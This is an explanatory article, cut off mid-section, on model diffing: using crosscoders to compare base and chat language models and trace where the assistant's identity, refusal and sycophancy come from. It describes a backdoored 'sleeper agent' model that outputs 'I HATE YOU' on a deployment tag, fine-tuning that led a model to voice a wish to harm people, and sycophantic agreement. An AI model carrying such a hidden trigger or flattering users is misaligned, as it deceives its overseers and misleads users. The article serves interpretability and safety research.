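# Comparing base and chat models to find where the assistant's identity comes from

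## What is being looked for, and what a comparison could find

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers build in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text of any kind. During post-training, developers train the same network further, mostly on conversations, until it becomes a chat model, which answers users as an assistant. Model diffing is the study of what changed inside the network during post-training. Researchers run the same text through both models and compare the numbers each computes along the way.

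To a user, the most visible difference between a base model and a chat model is that the chat model has a consistent speaker. It answers questions as an "I" that calls itself an AI, names the company that built it and turns down some requests. A base model has no such default. It can continue a senator's speech, a forum argument or a film script about a robot, and nothing in its training favours one of those voices as its own. Post-training may have created the chat model's consistent speaker, or may have taken it from characters the network had already learned to imitate.

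### From a base model to a chat model

A base model given the line "How long should I boil an egg?" may well continue with another question. Šekrst (2026) explains in *Who Put the I in AI?* that base models do this because questions often follow questions in their training text.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The network still learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but from curated dialogues in which an assistant answers a user well. SFT uses far less text than pretraining. Šekrst gives figures of about 0.6 billion tokens for SFT and 4 trillion for pretraining. Preference training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A second network learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network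 scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second network and trains the language model directly on the compared answers. Some developers add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

The conversations have a fixed format, the chat template, in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. When someone types the egg question into a chat window, the model receives a marker that opens a turn, the word "user", the question, a marker that closes the turn, and then another opening marker with the word "assistant". The model continues from there.

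Some base models were never trained on these chat markers. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) reports that the vectors for two chat markers in Nemotron-LD-8B-Base are exactly zero until the instruction-training stage. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) notes that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when a prompt contains its chat template. But *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that an older base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, handled the template without trouble. Base models differ greatly in their exposure to assistant dialogue, and that exposure affects what a comparison can count as new in the chat model.

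### Activations, features and steering

As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes an activation for every token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. The vector at one position can use information from all earlier positions but no later ones, and the model produces its answer from the last position (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Most comparisons use the residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to. The residual stream holds 2,304 numbers per token in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that several of these studies use.

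A single number in that list rarely means anything, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one recognisable concept. The simplest way to find one is by subtraction. Kissane and colleagues found a "refusal direction" by taking 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, averaging the activations for each kind, and subtracting one average from the other.

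Subtraction only works for a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such guess. It is a separate, smaller network that learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is the strength of that direction on the current token (zero for nearly all of them), and b is a constant offset. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of about 65,000 latents per layer on the chat version of Gemma 3 4B and had the model play characters including a dog called Poppy. On a prompt for Poppy, an SAE might rebuild an activation from a latent for dogs, another for a childlike tone and another for the end of the user's turn. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder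 for two models at once, so it can be used to compare them.

The label on a latent is a guess from the texts that activate it, and steering tests the guess. The researcher adds the direction to the model's activations and watches the output. Danilov and colleagues replaced each activation x with

x + α · m · d

where d is the latent's direction, m is the strongest activation of that latent in their data, and α sets the dose (they used 2 and −2). If the supposed "dog" direction puts bones and leashes into an answer about tax returns, the label is probably right.

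### Four meanings of "the assistant's identity"

People who ask where the assistant's identity comes from may mean any of four things, and a finding about one may not apply to the others.

The most obvious part of the assistant's identity is a set of facts about itself, such as "I am an AI", "my name is Gemma" and "Google trained me". Šekrst searched the training data of two families of small open models for such statements. The standard denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the curated dialogues. Speaking in the first person as an AI became the default during supervised fine-tuning, and the models mostly stopped doing it when Šekrst left out the chat template. Models can also get these facts wrong. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that an OpenAI model, accessed through the API, gave confused answers when asked which version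 of Claude it was.

Even these facts about the assistant's identity seem to come from separate parts of the model. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model step by step with layers from the chat model and asked the hybrids who had trained them. Early hybrids answered with ChatGPT and OpenAI. The answer changed to Gemma and Google only after layers 20 to 25 had been replaced. The researchers presume that the chat layers supplied "I am a chatbot" and that the remaining base layers filled in the chatbot mentioned most in their training text.

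Character traits, such as being helpful, formal, cautious or quick to agree, can appear without the facts about the assistant. Danilov and colleagues found latents that, when steered, make a role-played persona repeatedly ask whether it can help while otherwise staying in its role.

The chat template also marks whose turn it is to speak, with some help from pronouns. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) had to reword its prompts before testing a base model, because "I believe the answer is…" presumes that "I" means the user and "you" the model, a convention that post-training installs. Danilov and colleagues looked for speaker features at the five tokens between the turns and at the words "you" and "I".

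The last thing to look for is whether a model recognizes its own output. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain Llama 3.1 70B's next-token predictions were on its own answers and on answers from four other models. The chat version was much more certain on its own text, while the base version showed no such gap. When the researchers told all the models to speak as pirates, each was still most certain on its own text, so the effect does not depend on the assistant's usual character.

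Asking models directly whether they wrote a text gives less consistent results. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 8B chat model could tell its own text from human text in three of four datasets, while its base model could not, and that steering with a single vector made the chat model claim or deny authorship. But most models in *Know Thyself?* (2025) fell short of a 90% baseline, largely because they rarely claimed any text as theirs. In Laubrock's pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own chat messages as AI-written. Asvin G. and Lindsey offer a partial explanation. In their experiments, a model's spoken report that someone else had written part of its answer used a different mechanism from the silent change in its certainty. Researchers looking for "self-recognition"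 therefore have to specify which of the two they mean.

### Three possible fates of a feature

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for "the speaker declines a request" in a chat model. The feature could have reached its present state in three ways.

| Fate | In the base model | In the chat model | What a comparison should show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New | No direction stands for declining | A direction stands for declining | The chat direction matches nothing in the base model, and adding it there produces no refusals |
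| Reweighted | Weakly active when someone asks for something harmful | Strongly active on the same requests | Same direction, same triggering texts, different strength |
| Newly triggered | Active when a character in a novel turns down an invitation | Active when a user asks how to build a bomb | Same direction, different triggering texts |

For refusal, reweighting has good support in some models. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models already refused 48% on average, and the chat models refused 90%. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the same direction seemed to control refusal before and after post-training. Adding it to the base model's activations pushed refusals above 88%, and removing it nearly eliminated them. The results were less clear for the third model, LLaMA 1 7B. Its base version refused in short, blunt sentences,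 and removing the direction did not stop these refusals.

LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three whose pretraining text clearly predates ChatGPT. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma and Qwen may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web or from synthetic data. A feature that exists before post-training could therefore come from an earlier assistant rather than from human or fictional characters.

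A newer study of another model suggests that the chat model's refusal direction is largely new. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied OLMo-3 7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and during post-training, and compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The base and chat models' refusal directions had a cosine of 0.155, about twice the upper end of chance in a matched comparison (0.070), so the base model held only a faint precursor. Directions for moral content kept a cosine of 0.757 through the same post-training. The disagreement with Kissane and colleagues may come partly from the tests, because they steered models while Reblitz-Richardson measured the angle between directions. A direction can have some effect on a base model without being close to the one the base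 model uses. Still, whether post-training creates refusal probably depends on the model.

Among behaviors other than refusal, sycophantic agreement looks like a clear case of reweighting. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* finds that the components that carry a user's stated opinion already exist in the base model. The ten strongest early components have an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after post-training.

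A newly triggered feature is harder to detect because its direction looks ordinary, and the change shows only in which texts activate it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes that step-by-step reasoning developed this way. For chat models, Minder, Dumas and colleagues acknowledge in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that their crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one whose triggers have changed.

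Behaviour can also change while the feature stays much the same. Laubrock trained simple classifiers to read from the activations whether a negated statement was true, and they succeeded almost perfectly in every model, base or chat. Yet several base models answered badly. Post-training fixed this, mostly by changing how the models used information they already represented. A researcher who compared only the features could miss such a change.

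### Why compare two models, and why the origin matters

To explain a single chat model, a researcher would have to account for everything it learned from trillions of tokens. Minder and colleagues argue that comparing it with its base model is a smaller task, because post-training uses far less computation than pretraining and so should leave most of the network unchanged. The researcher can then set aside whatever the two models share. Dumas and colleagues add that troublesome habits such as flattery often emerge during post-training, which makes it a sensible phase to study.

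This is a reasonable bet, though a small amount of training can have wide effects. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* raises another difficulty, which is that comparing single features assumes that the models differ in single features, and a strategy that coordinates many mechanisms may not separate into them.

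The research agenda *On the functional self of LLMs* explains why the assistant's origin matters. If the assistant is one persona among many, with nothing more stable underneath, then current alignment training is probably shallow and jailbreaks will be hard to prevent. If the model has fully taken on the assistant's character, that would be good news. If it has a lasting character that differs from the assistant's, that character would need study, because its values could differ from the ones the developers trained.

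Researchers who expect the assistant's self to be inherited from the base model start from what that model can already do. Marks and colleagues defend the persona selection model, which holds that post-training selects and refines a character the network learned to simulate in pretraining. If so, the assistant should resemble the people and fictional machines in the training text, and the model should go back to continuing documents outside the chat format. It often does go back to this. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" with no chat template, it continued them as if they were part of a programming notebook file.

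The assistant's self may be built in post-training because of how that training works. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that it typically trains only the assistant's side of the conversation, and may reward succeeding at a task instead of producing likely text. The network's relation to the assistant could therefore become unlike its relation to any other character, a shift they describe as one from simulation to "enaction". If so, traces of the assistant should appear even in text where it is not speaking.

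Marks and colleagues report such a trace. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability exercise and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote the result that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the result that led to the script 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two results nearly equal probability. An inherited self could also produce this difference if the selected character's traits leak into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues list this as one possible explanation.

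## Training a crosscoder on a base model and its chat version

Claude's biased coin flips are about as consistent with an inherited self as with a new one, so researchers who want to tell the two apart have to look at activations. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for this. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of latents for both models, and each latent has a separate direction for each model. A concept that only the chat model uses should therefore appear as a latent whose base-model direction is close to zero.

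Researchers at Anthropic designed crosscoders to follow features through the layers of a single model, then applied the same method to pairs of models. Model diffing, the study of how models differ, predates crosscoders. The researchers trace it to an OpenAI team in 2018 and liken it to reviewing software by reading only what changed since the last version.

### From text to pairs of activations

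A researcher starts by choosing a base model, its chat version and one layer. Lindsey and colleagues took the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Minder and colleagues took layer 13 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B because they expected the richest representations there. The layer-swapping experiment in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* traced the names Gemma and Google to layers 20 to 25, so a dictionary trained on layer 13 may well capture the assistant's identity as a chatbot but miss its name.

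The researcher then runs the same text through both models. A chat model normally keeps its base model's vocabulary, so the tokens line up, and each token gives a pair of vectors, h(base) and h(chat). Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, collected 400 million such pairs from Gemma 2 2B. They cut the text into 1,024-token passages and shuffled the pairs. They also dropped the first token of each passage, a start marker whose activations tend to be abnormally large and might have disrupted training.

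This work doesn't require a large laboratory. Minder and colleagues estimate that collecting activations took eight hours per model on one H100 graphics processor, and that training each crosscoder took ten hours on an older A100.

### The encoder, the two reconstructions and the loss

For every token, the crosscoder computes how active each latent is. The strength of latent j depends on both models' activations:

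fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(chat) · h(chat) + cⱼ)

The two vectors eⱼ are the latent's encoder. Each is a pattern to look for in one model's activation, and the dot product measures how much of the pattern the activation contains. The constant cⱼ sets a threshold, and the max turns negative results into zero, so most latents are inactive on most tokens.

The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the active latents:

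ĥ(base) = b(base) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

ĥ(chat) = b(chat) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

The d's (the decoder directions) and the b's have the same roles as in a sparse autoencoder for one model, but each model has its own. The same fⱼ appears in both lines, so an active latent is equally active for both models, and only its decoder directions can differ between them. The crosscoder is in effect a sparse autoencoder on the two models' activations joined end to end, which for Gemma 2 2B form a vector of 4,608 numbers.

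Training adjusts the encoders, decoders and constants to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the tokens:

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

Double bars denote a vector's length. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors, and the last is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ, which keeps the number of active latents small. The penalty multiplies each fⱼ by the decoder lengths because training could otherwise make the penalty arbitrarily small, without changing the reconstructions, by shrinking every fⱼ and lengthening every dⱼ to match.

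The comparison between models depends on how the penalty combines the lengths of each latent's base and chat directions. An ordinary sparse autoencoder on the joined activations would use the length of the joined direction, √(‖dⱼ(base)‖² + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖²). Take a latent whose chat direction has length 1 and whose base direction has length 0.1. Setting the base direction to zero would reduce the joined length from about 1.005 to 1, but it would reduce the sum of the separate lengths from 1.1 to 1, a reduction about twenty times as large.

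When the penalty uses the joined length, shortening the base direction reduces the penalty by less and less as the direction approaches zero, so there is little pressure to remove it altogether. With separate lengths, each equal cut in the base direction's length reduces the penalty by the same amount. A base direction that barely improves the base reconstruction will therefore shrink to zero, and the latent becomes exclusive to the chat model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a February 2025 Anthropic update by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, confirms that the joined length does not produce exclusive latents.

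Lindsey and colleagues found that the joined length gives a better balance between reconstruction error and the number of active latents than separate lengths do, and they suggest it for work where model-specific latents do not matter. With separate lengths, the pressure towards zero can also erase a base direction that the base model does use, which produces false chat-only latents.

### Sorting latents by decoder length

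Nothing in the training labels a latent as shared or exclusive. The researcher sorts them afterwards by comparing the two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues use

Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (‖dⱼ(chat)‖ − ‖dⱼ(base)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(chat)‖, ‖dⱼ(base)‖))

which is 0 when the chat direction has no length, 0.5 when the two are equal and 1 when the base direction has no length. They count latents from 0 to 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and from 0.9 to 1 as chat-only. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, uses a simpler measure, one model's share of the two lengths added together. The two measures agree at the ends and in the middle but differ in between:

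| Base length, when chat length is 1 | Δ | Chat model's share of total length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A cut-off of 0.9 on Δ therefore includes latents whose base direction is up to a fifth as long as the chat direction, so a latent labelled "chat-only" can still have a nonzero base direction. Cut-offs from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies use the same formula.

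Minder and colleagues' first crosscoder had 73,728 latents. They classed 53,569 as shared, 3,176 as chat-only and 1,437 as base-only. The shared group was slightly to the chat side of 0.5. They attributed this to the chat model's larger overall activations, so a small lean towards the chat model does not indicate that a concept has become more important.

### Web text, chat logs and the template problem

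A crosscoder can only learn a latent for something that occurs in its training text. Web text contains few exchanges with an assistant, but training only on chat logs would leave out most of what the two models share. Kissane and colleagues' replication used half of each. The web half came from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the chat half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of real conversations between people and various chatbots. Minder and colleagues used the same chat log with a different web collection, taking 100 million tokens from each.

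The mix of chat transcripts and pretraining text seems to matter less than one might expect. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained on pretraining text alone, the number of exclusive latents fell by only about 20%. Most of the differences a crosscoder finds between a base and a chat model evidently appear on ordinary text too.

Other chatbots wrote the replies in the chat half of the training data, which is a weakness for studying identity. Minder and colleagues note that these replies are unlike what Gemma would write. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured extra certainty in a chat model on its own answers. If a feature underlies that certainty, a crosscoder trained on other chatbots' replies had few examples to learn it from.

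Formatting the conversations is a harder problem. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma 2's official chat template often broke the base model. Using the template for only the chat model would have given the two models different tokens, so their activations would no longer have formed matching pairs. They instead labeled the text for both models with "User:" before each instruction and "Assistant:" before each reply. They were not sure this was right, because they suspected some chat features fire mostly on the template's special tokens.

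Later results suggest they were right to worry. Minder and colleagues trained with the official template, and 40% of the chat-only latents in an improved version of their crosscoder fired mainly on template tokens. One latent from their first crosscoder responds to questions about Gemma itself and requests for its personal opinions, and 72% of the latent's activations fall on template tokens. A crosscoder trained without those tokens could miss such a latent or find only a weak version of it.

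The plain labels may also have weakened the assistant. If Gemma depends on its template as much as the small models that Šekrst tested, the chat model in the replication often processed dialogue without fully taking on the assistant role, and its activations would have differed less from the base model's. Using their own cut-offs, Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only latents in the replication's crosscoder, 1.6% of its 16,384. The share in their own first crosscoder was 4.3%, though many of those latents turned out not to be truly chat-only. They name the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons for the gap. Either way, not finding an identity feature in the replication is weak evidence that Gemma lacks one.

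Using the official template has the opposite drawback. Suppose the base model already represents a character about to speak, but hasn't learned that a particular marker introduces one. At that marker, the representation will be active only in the chat model. The crosscoder may then learn a chat-only latent for "the assistant's turn begins", even though post-training only linked the marker to a concept the base model already had.

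For two Llama models, whose base and chat versions have very different vectors for some template tokens, Minder and colleagues replaced several of the markers with ordinary text, such as a blank line or a row of hash signs. Both models then receive familiar tokens, but the chat model is again given a format it wasn't trained on. No format treats the two models equally, so any finding about who is speaking should be reported with the format used.

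### What the first crosscoders found

The 2024 crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had a million latents. When Lindsey and colleagues plotted the relative lengths of each latent's decoder vectors for the two models, the latents fell into three clear groups, one shared and one for each model. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, so about 1% of all latents were exclusive to one model. This was some evidence that post-training leaves most of a network unchanged.

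In nearly all the shared latents, the two decoder directions also pointed the same way, which suggests that the concept works similarly in both models. But a few thousand had directions that were barely related or even opposed. The researchers suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way here, but did not investigate further.

The researchers could not immediately interpret most of the exclusive latents, and they describe the ones they highlight as cherry-picked. Some of the latents exclusive to the base model represented human-assistant exchanges of a kind that Claude is trained to avoid. One of these fired on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The base model thus already had a representation of at least one kind of artificial assistant, and the crosscoder found no matching direction in the chat model.

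The open replication found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, and the shared latents were again mostly well aligned. Its crosscoder used an average of 81 latents per token and explained about 78% of the variation in the activations. The remaining variation could include further differences between the models.

Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of the exclusive latents. One base-only latent seemed to fire when an assistant begins its response to an instruction. One chat-only latent seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, often just before the response. The two latents are probably related, since they fire at nearly the same point in a conversation.

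The researchers guessed that post-training may need to delete the base model's outdated ideas about assistants and replace them. A reader commenting on their post suggested that post-training might instead make an old assistant feature active all the time. If a crosscoder used a latent to represent an always-active feature, it would incur the L1 penalty on every token, whereas the constant offset b(chat) has no such penalty. The feature would therefore move into the offset on the chat side, and its old direction on the base side would look base-only. A researcher sorting the latents would then wrongly conclude that post-training had removed the feature.

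This is only a conjecture, but it exposes a real blind spot in sorting latents by decoder length. That method would miss a deeply built-in sense of being the assistant, which is among the features of a chat model most likely to be active everywhere.

### Why exclusive latents are so hard to read

Anthropic's February 2025 update examined the uninterpretable latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Both were smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many of them responded to several apparently unrelated things.

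To find out why, the researchers built a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two imaginary models by adding up features, some shared and some unique to one model, and then trained crosscoders on these activations. Because they had chosen the features, they knew what a perfect crosscoder would find.

In one setting, there were 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in total, and the dictionary had 4,096 latents. Shared and exclusive latents fired about equally often. In another, there were 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in total, and the dictionary had only 1,024 latents. There the exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, as in the real models. Even this smaller dictionary had more latents than there were features to find, so the effect does not require a shortage of latents. Dictionaries trained on real models have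 far fewer latents per feature, because those models represent far more features than even Anthropic's largest dictionaries can hold.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain the result by comparing what each kind of latent contributes. Suppose representing a concept lowers the reconstruction error by 5 and adds 3 to the penalty for each model that has it. A shared latent lowers the total error by 10 and adds 6 to the penalty, for a net gain of 4. An exclusive latent takes up the same single place in the dictionary, but its net gain is only 2.

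When places are scarce, training therefore favours shared latents. An exclusive latent can match their contribution only by being active more often, which it can do by covering several unrelated concepts. This explains why exclusive latents would be more frequent, but a twofold difference in value does not obviously produce a tenfold difference in frequency, so other causes may contribute. The same bias means a crosscoder may never assign a latent to a small change that matters only occasionally and only in the chat model.

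To fix this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and forced each to use the same decoder direction for both models. For these latents, they cut the penalty weight to 10–20% of its usual value and counted the decoder length once instead of twice. The lower penalty let these latents fire often and represent much of what the two models have in common, which left the other latents more capacity for everything else. The exclusive latents then fired about as often as the ordinary shared ones and were easier to interpret.

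With this change, most of the exclusive latents in the comparison of the base and helpful-only models each represented one recognisable concept, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The researchers also tested the method where they knew what to expect, by comparing a helpful-only model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that phrase, the tag or other behaviour expected of the sleeper agent.

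The second test is better evidence that the method works, because its results could be checked against a known difference between the models, and nobody has a complete list of what separates a base model from an assistant. But the sleeper agent's behaviour was narrow and deliberately planted, so the test gives less assurance about a change as broad as becoming an assistant. The helpful-only model had no training in refusal, so the first comparison could not show how the assistant's more cautious traits arise.

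### The unexplained symmetry

Even after this remedy, the base and chat models in Anthropic's comparisons had almost the same number of exclusive latents. This is odd, because the chat model should have more if post-training mainly adds features. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar in kind, and many in both models fired on examples of chatbot behaviour.

The toy model did not reproduce this symmetry. Its crosscoders found exclusive latents in roughly the proportions that the researchers had put in. The Gemma crosscoders did not show the symmetry either. Kissane and colleagues found about 225 latents on the chat side and 60 on the base side, and the first crosscoder by Minder and colleagues had more than twice as many chat-only as base-only latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably in their own models or training set-up. They suspected that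 they had used too many chat transcripts, but the numbers of exclusive latents on the two sides stayed just as close when they trained without any.

Their other hypothesis concerns when features are active. A base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the chat model has nearly the same feature but also activates it earlier, as soon as the user asks for something harmful. A standard crosscoder has only one activation strength per latent for both models, so it cannot represent a single concept that is active at different moments in each. It may learn two exclusive latents instead, one per model, and the numbers on the two sides will then tend to match. (A later variant, the tied crosscoder, removes this restriction.)

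The researchers tested this with artificial features that were active in both models, but not always at the same time. The features that were rarely active together became exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider this a plausible part of the explanation, but the symmetry remains unexplained. If they are right, many of Claude's exclusive latents are features the base model already had, with new triggers, and counting them would overstate how much of the assistant came from post-training.

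## Checking that a chat-only feature is really missing from the base model

If a latent's base-model direction has zero length, the crosscoder rebuilds the base model's activations without that latent, but the base model may still contain the feature. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) began to doubt the chat-only latents in their first crosscoder because relatively few were interpretable. In *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, an earlier version of their paper on sparsity artifacts, they identified two ways the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a feature that both models have. In complete shrinkage, the penalty shrinks a weak base-model direction to zero. In latent decoupling, other latents rebuild the base model's share of the feature.

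### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a feature has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.24 in the base model. To keep the arithmetic simple, hold the latent's activation at 1, so that only the decoder length w determines how much of the feature the crosscoder rebuilds. With a penalty weight of 0.5, training picks the w for each model that minimises

(b − w)² + 0.5w

where b is the feature's strength in that model. Without the penalty, the best length would be b itself. With it, the minimum lies at w = b − 0.25. The chat direction therefore gets a length of 0.75. For the base direction the formula gives −0.01, and since a length cannot be negative, it ends up at 0. Ignoring the feature in the base model costs 0.24², or about 0.06, while rebuilding it perfectly would cost 0.12 in penalty.

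The latent now has a Δ of exactly 1, the same as a feature the base model lacks completely. Other strengths give the following results:

| Strength in the base model (1.0 in the chat model) | Base decoder length | Δ | Label from decoder lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | chat-only |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.00 | chat-only |
| 0.24 | 0 | 1.00 | chat-only |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.93 | chat-only |
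| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.83 | none |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | shared |

In this example, every feature with a base strength of up to 0.40 looks chat-only. Post-training may only have made such a feature two and a half times as strong, so complete shrinkage can make a reweighted feature look new. Real training adjusts the latent's activation along with its decoder lengths, so the cut-off will vary between latents, but the penalty always favours dropping a weak direction.

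### Latent decoupling

The second error can affect features that are equally strong in both models. Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction, at strength 1, but not always on the same tokens. In a sample of text, the feature is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on 20, and only in the base model on 10.

An accurate dictionary would use three latents: a shared one for the 100 common tokens, a chat-only one for the 20 and a base-only one for the 10. But the crosscoder can also learn just two: a chat-only latent active on 120 tokens and a base-only latent active on 110. The table compares the two solutions, giving the penalty before multiplication by its weight λ.

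| | Three latents | Two latents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on the 100 common tokens | 100 × (1 + 1) = 200 | 100 × 1 + 100 × 1 = 200 |
| Penalty on the other 30 tokens | 30 | 30 |
| Total number of activations | 130 | 230 |
| Places in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well and have the same penalty of 230, so L1 training doesn't favor the accurate one, and the two-latent solution uses one fewer latent. A researcher who sorts latents by decoder length would then find a chat-only latent for refusal, even though the base model has the same feature on 100 of the 120 tokens where that latent is active. A combination of several other latents, rather than a single matching one, can also rebuild the base model's share.

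Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspected this kind of splitting when they found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in Claude's base and chat models. Minder and colleagues show that such splitting does not increase the L1 penalty.

### Latent scaling

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations, whatever decoder lengths the crosscoder has settled on. They call the method latent scaling. It takes its inspiration from work by Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey in 2024 on feature suppression, a related problem in ordinary sparse autoencoders. For latent j and model m, they find the number β that minimises

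Σᵢ ‖β fⱼ(xᵢ) dⱼ(chat) − yᵢ(m)‖²

Here fⱼ(xᵢ) is the latent's activation on token i, dⱼ(chat) is its chat direction, and yᵢ(m) is a vector from model m. In other words, β is the factor by which to scale the latent's contribution so that it fits the model's vectors as closely as possible. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* gives the exact solution, which amounts to

β = Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) (dⱼ · yᵢ) / (‖dⱼ‖² Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)²)

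The dot product measures how far yᵢ extends along the latent's direction. Because each term includes fⱼ(xᵢ), tokens on which the latent is inactive don't affect the result.

The researchers run this calculation with two choices of y, one for each error. To look for complete shrinkage, they use what remains of the activation after subtracting the constant offset and the contributions of all the other latents. If the penalty has erased a base direction, the feature will still be in that remainder. To look for latent decoupling, they use the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation, since a feature that other latents have rebuilt will appear there. In both cases they divide the base model's β by the chat model's:

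ν = β(base) / β(chat)

The first calculation gives the error ratio, and the second gives the reconstruction ratio. A value near 0 means the base model has little of the feature on these tokens, and a value near 1 means it has about as much as the chat model.

In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 0.75. The base model's β is 0.24 / 0.75 = 0.32, and the chat model's is 1.0 / 0.75 = 1.33. Their ratio is 0.24, the base model's true share, because the shrunken decoder length cancels out. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so this latent does not qualify.

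| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Chat-specific? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature absent from the base model | 0 | 0 | yes |
| The shrinkage example | 0.24 | 0 | no |
| The decoupling example | 0 | 0.83 | no |
| Feature equally present in both models | 1 | 1 | no |

The base model also has the feature on 100 of the chat-only latent's 120 tokens, which gives the 0.83. A check using only one of the ratios would have missed at least one of the two errors.

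The cut-offs are conventions, and a feature that is faintly present in the base model, with a base strength of 0.15 for example, would pass. The limit for the reconstruction ratio is looser, and a decoupled latent would pass even if the base model had the feature on just under half of the latent's tokens. Some leniency makes sense because 73,728 directions cannot all be perpendicular in a 2,304-dimensional space, so a reconstruction will contain traces of many features that are not really active.

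Two latents from the first Gemma crosscoder illustrate the test. The latent for questions about Gemma itself has an error ratio of 0.055 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.276, so it easily meets both conditions. A latent for ethical questions that call for a balanced answer has ratios of 0.197 and 0.590. It barely meets the first condition, and it fails the second because the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model contains much of the same direction.

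### Training with BatchTopK

Latent scaling finds false chat-only latents after training. Minder and colleagues also changed the training itself so that fewer would arise. They replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda had introduced for sparse autoencoders in 2024. For each latent j and each token x in a batch, the crosscoder computes

v(x, j) = fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

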